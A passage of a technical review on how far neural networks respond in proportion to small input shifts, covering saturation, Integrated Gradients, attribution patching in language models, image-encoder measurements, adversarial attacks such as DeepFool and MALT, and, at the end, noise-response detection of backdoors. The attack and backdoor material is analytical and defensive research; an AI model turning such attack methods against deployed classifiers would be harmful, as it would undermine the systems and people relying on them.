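The share of saturated units does not reliably indicate whether a layer responds in proportion to a shift. Suppose 90 units sit at −10 and ten at 0, and the shift raises each pre-activation by 0.5. The 90 saturated units contribute almost nothing to either the response or the linear prediction, so the ratio of response to prediction is 98%, the same as for a single unit at 0. A large enough shift breaks proportionality wherever the units start. Each sigmoid unit's output always changes by less than 1, so the layer's response stays below the sum of the |vᵢ|, while any nonzero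 linear prediction grows with the shift and eventually exceeds that sum.

### Contraction curves in sigmoid autoencoders

An early measurement of how the response changes with distance comes from research on autoencoders. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes a hidden representation of the input, and the network learns to reconstruct the input from that representation. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) added a penalty on the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian to the training objective, so that the representation would change little when the input changes slightly. They called the result a contractive autoencoder.

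For a one-layer sigmoid encoder with outputs hᵢ, the penalty has a simple form, which Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) give in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*:

‖J‖² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

Training can make the Jacobian small by shrinking the weights W or by saturating the units, since the slope of a sigmoid unit, hᵢ(1 − hᵢ), is close to zero when hᵢ is near 0 or 1. The size of the Jacobian alone is not enough to determine which of these happened.

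To see what happens farther from the data, Rifai and colleagues took an image from the validation set, picked a random point at distance r from it, and divided the distance between their representations by r. They averaged this ratio over many pairs and plotted it against r to get a contraction curve. A linear encoder would give a horizontal line.

For most of the models they compared, the ratio fell with distance, which they attributed to growing saturation. For the contractive autoencoder, it rose and then fell, peaking at about the largest distance between two training examples. This rise and fall fits the sigmoid example. Units that start in the flat parts of their curves respond more than the Jacobian predicts as the shift moves them into steeper parts, but at longer distances their bounded outputs lower the ratio. Adding a second contractive layer made the ratio change less over short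 and medium distances and moved the peak to a greater distance.

The saturation counts fit this account less well. Rifai and colleagues called a unit saturated if its output was below 0.05 or above 0.95, which for a sigmoid means a slope below 19% of the maximum. On MNIST, an average of 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated, but so were 79% of the units in a restricted Boltzmann machine, another model with a sigmoid encoder, and its ratio fell from the start. An autoencoder trained to remove Gaussian noise had only 18% of its units saturated, yet its ratio did not simply fall. Both that autoencoder and the contractive one had a very small Jacobian on MNIST, less than half the size of any other model's.

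Rifai and colleagues counted saturated units at the images but not at the shifted points, so they did not directly test whether saturation grew with the shift. Szymkowiak and colleagues also found a rise followed by a fall in image encoders that have no sigmoid units, so the pattern is not specific to sigmoids.

### Measuring saturation layer by layer

A graded measure avoids the need for a threshold. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, study a small network that physicists use to estimate how a proton's momentum is shared among its quarks and gluons. It has two hidden layers of 25 and 20 tanh units. They define the saturation of a layer as the average over its units of

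tanh²(pre-activation),

which equals one minus the average slope. The value is 0 when every unit is in the linear part of its curve and approaches 1 when all are flat. On this scale, the 0.05 and 0.95 thresholds that Rifai and colleagues used for sigmoids correspond to 0.81.

Chiefa and colleagues varied the size of the random weights before training and averaged the saturation over the inputs.

| Initial weights | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer |
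|---|---|---|
| Much larger than standard | 0.732 | 0.806 |
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.245 |
| Smaller | 0.162 | 0.008 |
| Much smaller | 0.022 | 0.000 |

Saturation increases with weight size in both layers. The first layer is more saturated at standard or smaller weights and the second at the largest weights, a change that a single number for the whole network would not show.

An independent check also indicated that the unsaturated networks behave linearly. If every tanh passed its input through unchanged, each equal step in the exponent that sets the weight scale would shrink the network's output by a factor of 65.21. The measured factor converged to this value for the smallest weights and deviated widely for larger ones. In training, networks with the smallest weights stalled at a high loss and improved only when their hidden layers began to saturate. Until then they could produce little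 more than weighted sums of their two inputs, which were not enough for this task.

The experiment changes the network's parameters, not its inputs, so it doesn't show how large an input shift can be before the response stops being proportional. In the first layer, doubling the weights has the same effect on the pre-activations as doubling the inputs, because the biases start at zero. But doubling only scales the inputs, whereas an input shift can move a given x in any direction. The experiment comes closest to testing the inputs with its finding that saturation was highest at small momentum fractions, where one of the two inputs, a logarithm, is largest in magnitude.

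### Gradient attribution and Integrated Gradients

An attribution method compares a network's output on the actual image with its output on a baseline, such as a black image, and divides the difference among the pixels. The simplest approach multiplies each pixel's gradient at the actual image by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The sum of these products is a linear prediction of the change in output, so it can be badly wrong when the network saturates.

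Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one ReLU,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Increasing the input from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the input gets no credit, even though it caused the entire change.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The credit for input i is

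(xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In general, the credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This is because Integrated Gradients divides the path integral for the response, given above, among the inputs. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

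Integrated Gradients accounts for the response to one particular shift but doesn't restore proportionality. In the same example, moving the input from 2 to 4 leaves the output at 1, so the average slope from the baseline to the input halves. Predicting the response to a longer shift still requires running the network further along the line.

Averaging over the line doesn't ensure that the steep stretch dominates, even though most of the output change happens there. Miglani and colleagues tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with three image classifiers, splitting each line where the logit had completed 90% of its change. In Inception-v3, this point was on average 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph. The remaining stretch accounted for only 10% of the change in output, but its vector of credits was about 2.5 times as long as that of the steep stretch. In the other two classifiers,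 it was 1.8 and 1.7 times as long.

Unlike with the flat ReLU, the gradient stayed well above zero along the flat stretch, so the network was still sensitive to individual pixels. The logit barely moved because the pixels' large positive and negative contributions along the line nearly cancelled. Miglani and colleagues call such a stretch saturated because the output is flat along it, but it need not contain any saturated units.

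The credits from the flat stretch also seem less useful. When Miglani and colleagues kept only the steep stretch, removing the highest-ranked pixels changed the output more, relative to removing the lowest-ranked ones, in all three classifiers. The credits also varied less when the image changed slightly. These tests are indirect because no one knows the correct credits for a real photograph. Later methods follow the same idea. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to the part of the line where the model makes its decision, and *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path that avoids flat stretches.

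### Saturated attention in language models

Researchers who study how language models work internally face the same problem with activations. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure the change in the output. Each component needs a separate run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

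Attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear prediction. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. The shift is to an activation inside the model rather than to the input, but the expansion is the same.

Kramár and colleagues found that the estimates miss important components when attention is saturated on the first prompt but not on the second. The copied query or key would change the attention weights substantially, but the gradient at the starting point is almost zero, so the estimate is too small, as in the sigmoid example. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear prediction only to the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On one pair of prompts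 in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, this correction produced most of the reduction in missed components.

Linear estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares estimated and measured effects for connections between components. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.53, so the estimates are about twice the measured effects, and the fit explains only 27% of the variation. For the most extreme connection, the output rises steeply and then levels off as the activation moves toward its new value. A unit pushed into the flat part of its response curve would produce this shape, although the shape alone doesn't identify the cause.

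Correcting the first nonlinearity after a component may not be enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from curvature in the rest of the network. For neurons, the curvature of the model's output was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. An unsaturated activation function at one neuron is therefore no evidence that the linear prediction for that neuron is accurate. This doesn't refute the result on queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax that can be extremely flat.

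Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the second-order term of the Taylor expansion by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The score can detect a unit that starts saturated. In the sigmoid example, an input of 4 and a shift of −4 give a score of 1.9. But the score can miss a unit that the shift itself saturates. At an input of 0, the second derivative is zero, so the score is too, although the response to a shift of +4 is only 48% of the prediction.

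When the shift is long, adding the second-order term only partly corrects the estimate. For the shift from 4 to 0, it raises the estimate from 15% to 43% of the true response. Splitting the shift into two equal steps, and recomputing the gradient and second derivative at the start of each, raises the estimate to 91%. Zhang and Wang use such a multi-step correction and prove that its error bound falls with the square of the number of steps. On the language model Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

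An option that takes less compute is to use the gradient halfway along the shift. In the sigmoid example, multiplying the slope at 2 by the size of the shift gives 87% of the actual response to the shift from 4 to 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that estimates with midpoint gradients are close to the effect of patching a model's whole internal state at the position where it reads out its answer.

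The errors vary greatly between components and models. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring a few components exactly could remove most of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests models that control robots from images and text. For one of them, π0.5, the estimates had no significant correlation with the measured effects. One type of instruction change, involving directions, had the largest positive estimate of all, but its measured effect was negative. A single saturating unit cannot reverse the sign, so the explanation must involve several units or a function that both rises and falls.

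### Telling saturation from other causes

Multiplication can also make a response fall short of its linear prediction, so a shortfall does not prove saturation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query 4x and a key 5x, whose product is 20x². Moving x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the linear prediction from x = 3 is a fall of 360. The response is half the prediction, close to the 48% for the sigmoid, so a measurement at this one shift size could not distinguish multiplication from saturation. Larger shifts in the opposite direction can distinguish them, because the product rises faster and faster as x increases, whereas a saturating unit levels off.

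Normalisation layers weaken a response because they divide a vector of activations by a measure of its size, so a change that lengthens the vector also increases the divisor. If a layer divides by the vector's length and that length starts at 5, a shift of length 5 at right angles to the vector moves the output by 77% of the linear prediction, and a shift of 10 moves it by 53%, even though no unit is saturated. With the divisor fixed at 5, the response is exactly proportional, so running the shifted input with the original divisors isolates the effect of rescaling. Edin and colleagues hold the divisors constant when they compute gradients, because rescaling otherwise hides the contribution of individual components by amplifying what remains when one is removed and the vector shrinks.

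Attention can also respond weakly because it holds the same information twice. In another example from Edin and colleagues, two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and the same value of 1, and a third has weight 0 and value 0. Removing either of the first two shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays the same. Removing both changes it. The softmax is at its steepest here, since α(1 − α) is largest at 0.5. The gradient of the output z with respect to score aⱼ separates the two explanations:

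∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the attention weight of position k and gₖ is the output's sensitivity to that weight. Saturation makes the products sⱼsₖ small, and duplicated information makes the differences gⱼ − gₖ small.

Edin and colleagues confirmed the duplication by removing the two largest attention scores in cases that met their criteria. Removing both had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. This comparison detects compensation but does not by itself rule out saturation. If a sigmoid unit has a total input of 8, with 4 from each of two inputs, its output falls by only 0.018 when one input is removed and by 0.5 when both are. The attention weights are also needed to tell whether the softmax was flat.

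Cancellation between paths can also make a linear estimate inaccurate. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, the total is 0.05. A linear estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 5% gives a total of 0.0025, which is twenty times too small, even though each part is nearly right. Kramár and colleagues treat this as separate from saturation and check for it by dividing the direct effect by the total. Of the three most important components that their correction for cancellation recovered, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so the ratio could not confirm cancellation there.

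When the output is a vector, its overall change can be smaller than proportional because the output saturates or because it changes direction along the way. Szymkowiak and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing the output's average speed along the shift with its speed at the start. Saturation slows the output, while a change of direction can leave it close to its starting point without slowing it.

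The most direct test for saturation is to record the pre-activations and slopes of all units at x and x + δ. If saturation is responsible, the units that matter for the output will have much smaller slopes at one input than at the other. Replacing the activation function of those units with its tangent line at x, then running the shifted input again, would move the response closer to the linear prediction. *Whose Effect Is It?* uses a similar intervention for attention. Keeping the attention weights fixed preserved 0.90 of the effect of patching the whole internal state, so changes in attention, saturated or not, could explain only a small part of that effect.

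## How far the linear regime reaches in trained image networks

Bounds and worked examples show what can break proportionality, but not how large a shift it takes in a real network. The most detailed measurements come from Szymkowiak and colleagues, who tested image encoders. An encoder outputs a vector of features called an embedding. A classifier's logits are weighted sums of these features, so if the encoder's response isn't proportional to the shift, the logits' response may not be either.

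### Size ratio, mean cosine and departure scale

Write the input shift as δ = ηu, where u is a direction of length 1 and η is the size of the shift. The response and the linear prediction are both vectors, so they can differ in length, in direction or in both. Szymkowiak and colleagues compare the two separately, averaging over a set of directions u:

size ratio = average of ‖f(x + ηu) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖ηJ(x)u‖²

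mean cosine = average cosine of the angle between f(x + ηu) − f(x) and J(x)u.

The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 for a linear network, and in other networks they approach 1 as η shrinks. The departure scale for a tolerance τ is the smallest η at which the size ratio leaves the interval from 1 − τ to 1/(1 − τ) or the mean cosine falls below 1 − τ.

The size ratio compares squared lengths, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the response is half as long as predicted. A tolerance of 10% allows ratios from 0.9 to 1.11, which is about 5% in length either way. It allows much more error in direction, because a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. At that angle, a response of exactly the predicted length leaves a remainder 45% as long as the prediction. Capping the remainder at 10% of the prediction would probably end the linear regime sooner.

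Averaging loosens the measure further, because Szymkowiak and colleagues test every random direction together with its opposite. Take the earlier example f(x) = x + 5x² at x = 0. For shifts to the right only, the size ratio leaves the 10% range at a shift of 0.011. If the average includes equal shifts to the left, the ratio stays in range up to 0.067, because the curvature adds to one response and subtracts from the other, which cancels most of the error. This cancellation doesn't occur for a shift with one fixed direction and sign. Some directions also depart from their predictions before the average does, so the departure scale is an upper limit on the range in which every direction follows its prediction.

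The main experiment covers seven encoders and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, one per class. For each photograph, Szymkowiak and colleagues computed the encoder's full Jacobian, then ran the encoder on copies of the photograph shifted in 2,048 random directions at 17 sizes, from 0.0066 to 66 gray levels. One gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. At the photographs' resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, that is a shift of length 1.52.

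They also checked the procedure on three artificial encoders with known answers. The linear encoder never departed from a proportional response, and for the other two, the measured departure scale was within 2% of the calculated scale on every image.

### A fraction of a gray level

The table gives the median departure scales in gray levels. The most sensitive direction is the one in which the Jacobian predicts the largest response (its leading singular direction).

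| Encoder | Training | Random directions, 10% tolerance | Random directions, 50% tolerance | Most sensitive direction, 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | ≤ 0.007 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Class labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | Class labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | ≤ 0.007 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Images only | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
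| CLIP | Images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 | ≤ 0.007 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 0.17 | 0.60 | ≤ 0.007 |

Rounding an image to whole brightness steps, as ordinary image files do, introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. In every encoder except DINOv2, the median linear regime along random directions is shorter than that. The white patch of 3 by 3 pixels described earlier has a length of 5.2, or 3.4 gray levels at this resolution, which is eleven times the longest median in the 10% column for random directions. However, a patch is not a random direction, and the table does not show how the encoders would respond to a patch.

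The Jacobian predicts that an input shift along the most sensitive direction will move the embedding 130 to 220 times as far as an equal shift along a random one. In every encoder, the linear regime along the sensitive direction is at most a quarter as long as along a random one. Four of the seven median lengths for the sensitive direction are at or below the smallest shift tested, so the true values could be lower.

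These results also hold in several other settings. Random noise is mostly fine-grained, so Szymkowiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on the three encoders trained with class labels, using shifts restricted to four bands of spatial frequency, from broad gradients of brightness to pixel-level detail. The medians stayed between 0.07 and 0.40 gray levels. The medians for unusual photographs, photographs that classifiers find hard, and images generated by Stable Diffusion stayed between 0.07 and 0.20. Individual images vary more, and those with fine texture, such as grass or foliage, tend to have longer linear regimes than those with large smooth areas.

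### Beyond the departure scale

Along random directions, the embedding at first moves farther than predicted. The median size ratio peaks at a shift of between 0.66 and 3.7 gray levels, then falls below 1 between 4 and 20 gray levels. The peak ratio ranges from 1.3 in ResNet-50 to 8.0 in CLIP, where the response is about 2.8 times as long as predicted. Contraction curves in sigmoid autoencoders rise and fall in the same way. The response also turns away from the predicted direction, and in six of the seven encoders the mean cosine between the two drops below 0.5 before the shift reaches one gray level.

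Along the most sensitive direction, the response is much smaller than the linear prediction even when the change is too small for a person to see. At 1.17 gray levels, the median size ratio is between 0.0006 and 0.032, so the embedding has moved only 2% to 18% of the predicted distance.

Much of this contrast may come from how the directions are selected. The most sensitive direction is the one with the steepest slope at x, so even if slopes varied haphazardly from point to point, the slope would tend to be lower a little farther along that direction. For the same reason, directions with unusually small slopes at x would tend to get steeper. Measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues fit this account. They ranked singular directions from most to least sensitive in three encoders and found that responses fell below the linear prediction for the most sensitive directions and above it for the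 least sensitive. The crossover came between ranks 256 and 512 in ResNet-50 but between 16 and 32 in ViT-S/16.

In the extreme case, the slope at x is zero. An embedding has far fewer dimensions than an image, so the Jacobian predicts no response in most input directions. For ResNet-50, these directions make up at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. In most images, a shift of around one gray level in these directions still produces as large a response as the Jacobian predicts for an average random direction. A random shift lies almost entirely in these dimensions, which could partly explain why the response exceeds the linear prediction.

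### Speed and steadiness

The later shortfall along random directions looks like saturation, since the response grows less and less for each additional unit of shift. To find out whether it is, Szymkowiak and colleagues followed the embedding as the input moved along a straight line. Its velocity at distance t is J(x + tu)u, and its speed is the length of that vector. They split the size ratio into two factors:

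size ratio = speed factor × steadiness

speed factor = mean squared speed along the line / squared speed at the start

steadiness = squared length of the response / (η² × mean squared speed along the line).

The squared lengths and speeds are averages over directions. Steadiness is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if the velocity is constant throughout.

An output that moves around the circle f(t) = (cos t, sin t) has a constant speed of 1, so its speed factor is 1. After half a turn, it is 2 away from its starting point, which is 64% of the linear prediction of π. The size ratio is 0.41, and all of the shortfall comes from steadiness. A sigmoid unit whose pre-activation moves from 0 to 4 covers 48% of the predicted distance, for a size ratio of 0.23. Its speed factor is 0.33 and its steadiness is 0.70, so most of the shortfall comes from lost speed. Its steadiness is below 1 because its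 speed is uneven, even though its direction never changes.

The four encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested this way behaved like the circle. Their speed factor rose to a peak between 2.3 and 6.3 and stayed above 1 up to the largest shift, while steadiness fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Among images whose size ratio rose above 1 and later fell back below it, at least 99% still had a speed factor above 1 at the point of return, with medians between 2.2 and 2.7. The embedding was on average moving faster than at the start, but it was closer to its starting point than the Jacobian predicted.

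Changes of direction account for this. The average cosine between the current and starting velocities dropped below 0.5 at about 0.3 gray levels in the three encoders trained with class labels and at 0.6 in DINOv2. Beyond 1.0 to 2.7 gray levels it was below 0.1, so the embedding was moving almost at right angles to its starting direction. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) also reports large changes of direction in the features of two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, as the input moves in a straight line. Across 1,000 input directions for each of ten ImageNet photographs, the curving did not depend on the direction.

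A weak response to a long shift therefore does not by itself prove saturation. A general loss of sensitivity cannot explain the shortfall. The speed factor describes the embedding as a whole, however, so some units may have been saturating while others became steeper.

The result may differ along the most sensitive direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not measure speed along it, but their separate figures for size and direction provide indirect evidence. In ResNet-50, the median size ratio leaves the 50% tolerance at 0.034 gray levels, whereas the mean cosine stays within it until 2.5. ConvNeXt-T and DINOv2 have similar gaps. Over that range, the embedding moves in roughly the predicted direction but much less far than predicted, which fits a loss of speed better than a change of direction. Saturation would produce this pattern, but so would a normalisation layer or any other mechanism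 that reduces the slope.

### The effect of training

Before training, the median departure scale of the three architectures with class labels was 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T. After training, all three were between 0.12 and 0.16. Depth also mattered much less after training. In ResNets of 8 to 218 layers, the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth at initialization but nearly the same at every depth after training on CIFAR-10. Results about networks with random weights, including the proof by Bartlett and colleagues that very wide ones are almost linear, may therefore be a poor guide to trained networks.

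Most of the change happens early in training. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained a separate ConvNeXt-T for 128 passes through ImageNet and measured it throughout. Its departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels for the first third of the first pass, fell to 1.4 by the end of that pass, and was 0.17 at the end of training. The excess response at medium distances also appeared during the first pass.

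How far the linear regime reaches also depends on what the network learns. Two ReLU networks were trained on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and the other with the same labels in shuffled order, which it could fit only by memorising the images. The response rose above the 10% tolerance in 85% of test images for the network trained on true labels and in none for the one trained on shuffled labels, whose departure scale was 2.5 times as long. A pair of networks with GELU units gave much the same result. Fitting images therefore does not produce the excess response in every nonlinear network. The excess may appear only once a network has become sensitive to the differences between real classes.

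Szymkowiak and colleagues fine-tuned the three ImageNet encoders, which had already learned real classes, on 1,000 images with shuffled labels. The excess persisted in all three. The departure scale stayed at 0.15 gray levels in ResNet-50, roughly doubled in ConvNeXt-T and grew fivefold in ViT-S/16.

The effect of adversarial training depends on the kind of attack. In ResNet-50s trained against shifts of limited total length, it shrank the linear prediction without extending its range. Their departure scales stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels however large the allowed attack was, while the mean squared length of the prediction fell by a factor of about 1,700. The peak size ratio rose from 2.6 to 658, but much of that increase comes from dividing by a far smaller prediction.

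Training against attacks that change each pixel by at most 4 gray levels extended the linear range. The departure scale rose from 0.23 to 0.38 gray levels in ResNet-50, from 0.13 to 0.42 in ConvNeXt-T and from 0.23 to 0.77 in a ViT-S/16. With a limit of 8 gray levels, however, ResNet-50's departure scale fell to 0.09. All of these values are much smaller than the attacks the networks were trained to resist.

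### ODIN and DeepFool outside the linear regime

Random directions may poorly represent the shifts that people use in practice, so Szymkowiak and colleagues tested two published methods along the methods' own steps on four ImageNet classifiers.

ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, moves each image by 0.357 gray levels in the direction that should raise the log-probability of its most likely class. The median departure scale along that direction was only 0.015 to 0.13 gray levels. In the median image, the log-probability changed by 31% to 64% of the linear prediction, depending on the classifier and the set of images. The change had the predicted sign in at least 97.8% of images. Softmax did not cause the shortfall, because ODIN first divides the logits by 1,000, which keeps softmax far from its flat regions.

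ODIN may need only the sign of the predicted change in score to be right, because it can tune the step size by trial. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a classifier's label, also relies on the predicted size. It linearizes the classifier, calculates the shift that would just reach the nearest class boundary, adds 2%, and repeats from the new point if the label has not changed. The first step would always succeed if the classifier followed its linear prediction, but it succeeded on 8.5% to 39.4% of images.

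These success rates understate the accuracy of the linear prediction. With a margin of only 2%, the first step fails whenever the gap between the two classes closes by less than 98% of the predicted amount. In the median image it closed by 66% to 94% of that amount, so many of the failures were near misses. DeepFool also recovers well by repeating the calculation. The median number of steps was one when the first step lay within the linear regime, and three or four when it was more than ten times too long. The final shift was typically within 0.6% of the shortest shift in the same direction that would have worked.

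First steps were much more likely to change the label when they were no longer than the departure scale. Such steps changed it in 57% to 90% of images, while longer ones did so in 0.2% to 6.0% for three of the classifiers and 25.5% for ConvNeXt-T. Median step sizes were only 0.06 to 0.13 gray levels.

### Evidence for a wider range

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that networks are almost linear over the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, and they build an attack on that idea. An attacker who wants to change a label has to choose a target class, and the leading attack, AutoAttack, tries the nine classes with the highest logits after the current one. MALT ranks classes by

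(logit of the current class − logit of the target) / ‖difference between the gradients of the two logits‖.

In a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with a target class is exactly the logit gap divided by the rate at which the gap closes. Suppose one class trails the predicted class by 2 and the gap closes by 1 per unit of shift, while another trails by 5 and the gap closes by 10 per unit. The second class has the lower logit, but its boundary is closer, at 0.5 units instead of 2.

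On ImageNet, MALT ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack and succeeded on every image where AutoAttack succeeded, plus a few more. The classifier Swin-L still labeled 59.84% of images correctly under MALT, against 59.90% under AutoAttack. This success is weak evidence of linearity, because MALT uses the linear calculation only to rank the classes. The ranking would be the same if every boundary were twice as far away as the Jacobian implied.

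Melamed and colleagues also test linearity directly, using the relative change in the gradient,

α = ‖∇N(x + v) − ∇N(x)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network and v the shift. They measured it on two classifiers trained to resist attacks, Swin-L on ImageNet and a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The shifts went up to 4 gray levels per pixel on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-100. For random shifts, α stayed very small. For shifts along the gradient it was larger, as small changes accumulated with distance, and it varied more between images. In plots for several example images, the logits on the way to an adversarial example also stayed close to their linear predictions.

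Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that lies in a flat subspace of the input space. They show that the gradient changes little, relative to its length, for shifts at right angles to the data. The proof rules out saturation by requiring an activation function whose slope never falls below some positive constant, such as a smoothed leaky ReLU.

### Whether the two sets of results conflict

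Szymkowiak and colleagues put the limit of the linear regime below one gray level, while Melamed and colleagues describe near-linearity at up to 4 or 8 gray levels. The two groups tested different networks, compared different quantities, used different directions and outputs, and had different criteria for what counted as close to linear.

The choice of networks explains part of the gap. Melamed and colleagues used robust classifiers, and robust training with a limit of 4 gray levels per pixel extended the encoders' linear regime by a factor of about two to three. But even at a generous tolerance of 50%, those encoders departed from linearity at 1.3 to 2.4 gray levels along random directions, so a random shift of 4 gray levels would still be outside the linear range.

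For random shifts, the choice of measure matters more, because the response can depart from the linear prediction while α is still small. A random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the linear prediction on ImageNet is typically about 0.0026 of what it would be along the gradient. If α is 0.1, the gradient has changed by a tenth of its length, and if that change lined up with the shift, it could contribute nearly 40 times as much as the linear prediction. In practice it would contribute much less, but even a weak alignment could double the response.

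The strongest evidence for a wide linear regime comes from shifts along the gradient itself, where the largest α on the way to v directly bounds the relative error. However, these shifts may have been shorter than the stated limit implies, because Melamed and colleagues scaled the gradient so that its largest entry equalled the limit. If the 150,528 entries followed a normal distribution, the largest would be about five times the root-mean-square value. A limit of 4 gray levels would then give a root-mean-square shift of about 0.8 gray levels, or less if the gradient were more uneven. A shift of 0.8 is close to the range that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured in robust encoders, although they used random directions.

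The outputs also differ, since one group looked at embeddings and the other at logits. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions can change direction without affecting a particular logit, so a logit could stay linear for longer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ODIN and DeepFool tests on ordinary classifiers measured quantities computed from the logits and found shortfalls well below one gray level. Szymkowiak and colleagues also ran DeepFool on robust ResNet-50s, and the departure scale again nearly separated the first steps that changed the label from those that did not.

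Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, also found that adversarially trained networks are significantly more linear around data than normally trained ones. They measured the length of the remainder in the features before the final layer without dividing it by the length of the linear prediction, so a smaller remainder does not necessarily mean a smaller relative error. In the encoders trained against shifts of limited length, the linear prediction became about 41 times shorter (the square root of 1,700). The remainder could shrink tenfold in such a network while the relative error quadrupled.

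Melamed and colleagues also set no tolerance for deviation from the linear prediction, so their results do not give the distance at which a network stops being almost linear. Philipp (2021) sets one in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, and his measure is the closest earlier one to the departure scale. He takes a random shift about as large as the typical variation between inputs and measures what fraction of it can be applied before the network's response is less than half or more than twice the linear prediction. He compares the response with the prediction along random output directions and pools 250 inputs at a time, so the result describes a network and a dataset together, not a single image.

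Philipp found that this fraction closely follows a quantity that is easier to compute, the nonlinearity coefficient:

NLC = √(mean squared linear prediction for a typical input variation / mean squared variation of the output).

Intuitively, a linear prediction cannot stay accurate once it leaves the range of values the network produces. If the Jacobian predicts that a typical input variation would move the output by ten times its actual spread, the prediction must fail about a tenth of the way through that variation. The linear prediction can therefore hold over at most about 1/NLC of a typical input variation, and in trained networks the fraction was somewhat smaller.

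Philipp tested fully connected networks, and those that learned anything useful finished training with coefficients between about 1 and 100. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values have a standard deviation of about 60 gray levels, a coefficient of 1 would limit the range to about 60 gray levels and a coefficient of 100 to about 0.6. These upper limits are mostly far above the departure scales of the image encoders, but the networks and the shifts are different. Philipp's shifts follow the natural variation of the data, so they consist largely of smooth changes. A factor of two is also a much wider tolerance than 10%.

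In ResNet-50, the measured extent of the linear regime depends on whether the tolerance covers only the size of the response or also its direction. At a 50% tolerance, the median size ratio stays in range up to 6.5 gray levels along random directions, but the mean cosine falls out of range at 0.82 gray levels. Checking size alone therefore gives a linear regime about eight times as long as checking both.

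## What small input noise reveals about a backdoored network

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and so can't apply the one shift that would expose it. Adding random noise doesn't require knowing the trigger. In *Noise-response Analysis for Rapid Detection of Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Erichson and colleagues add noise of increasing strength to a classifier's input images and record how its outputs change. They use the first-order expansion to predict the effect of the noise and look for the backdoor where that prediction fails.

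### The prediction for Gaussian noise

Suppose that every input value xᵢ receives its own random shift ξᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If gᵢ is the derivative of one logit with respect to input i, the linear prediction for the change in that logit is

g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + gₙξₙ.

Each term averages to zero, so the predicted mean change is zero. The terms are independent, so their variances add up to σ²Σgᵢ², and the predicted standard deviation is

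σ√(Σgᵢ²),

which is σ times the length of the gradient. (The paper has an exponent of −1/2 in place of the square root. This is a misprint, since it would make steeper networks respond less.)

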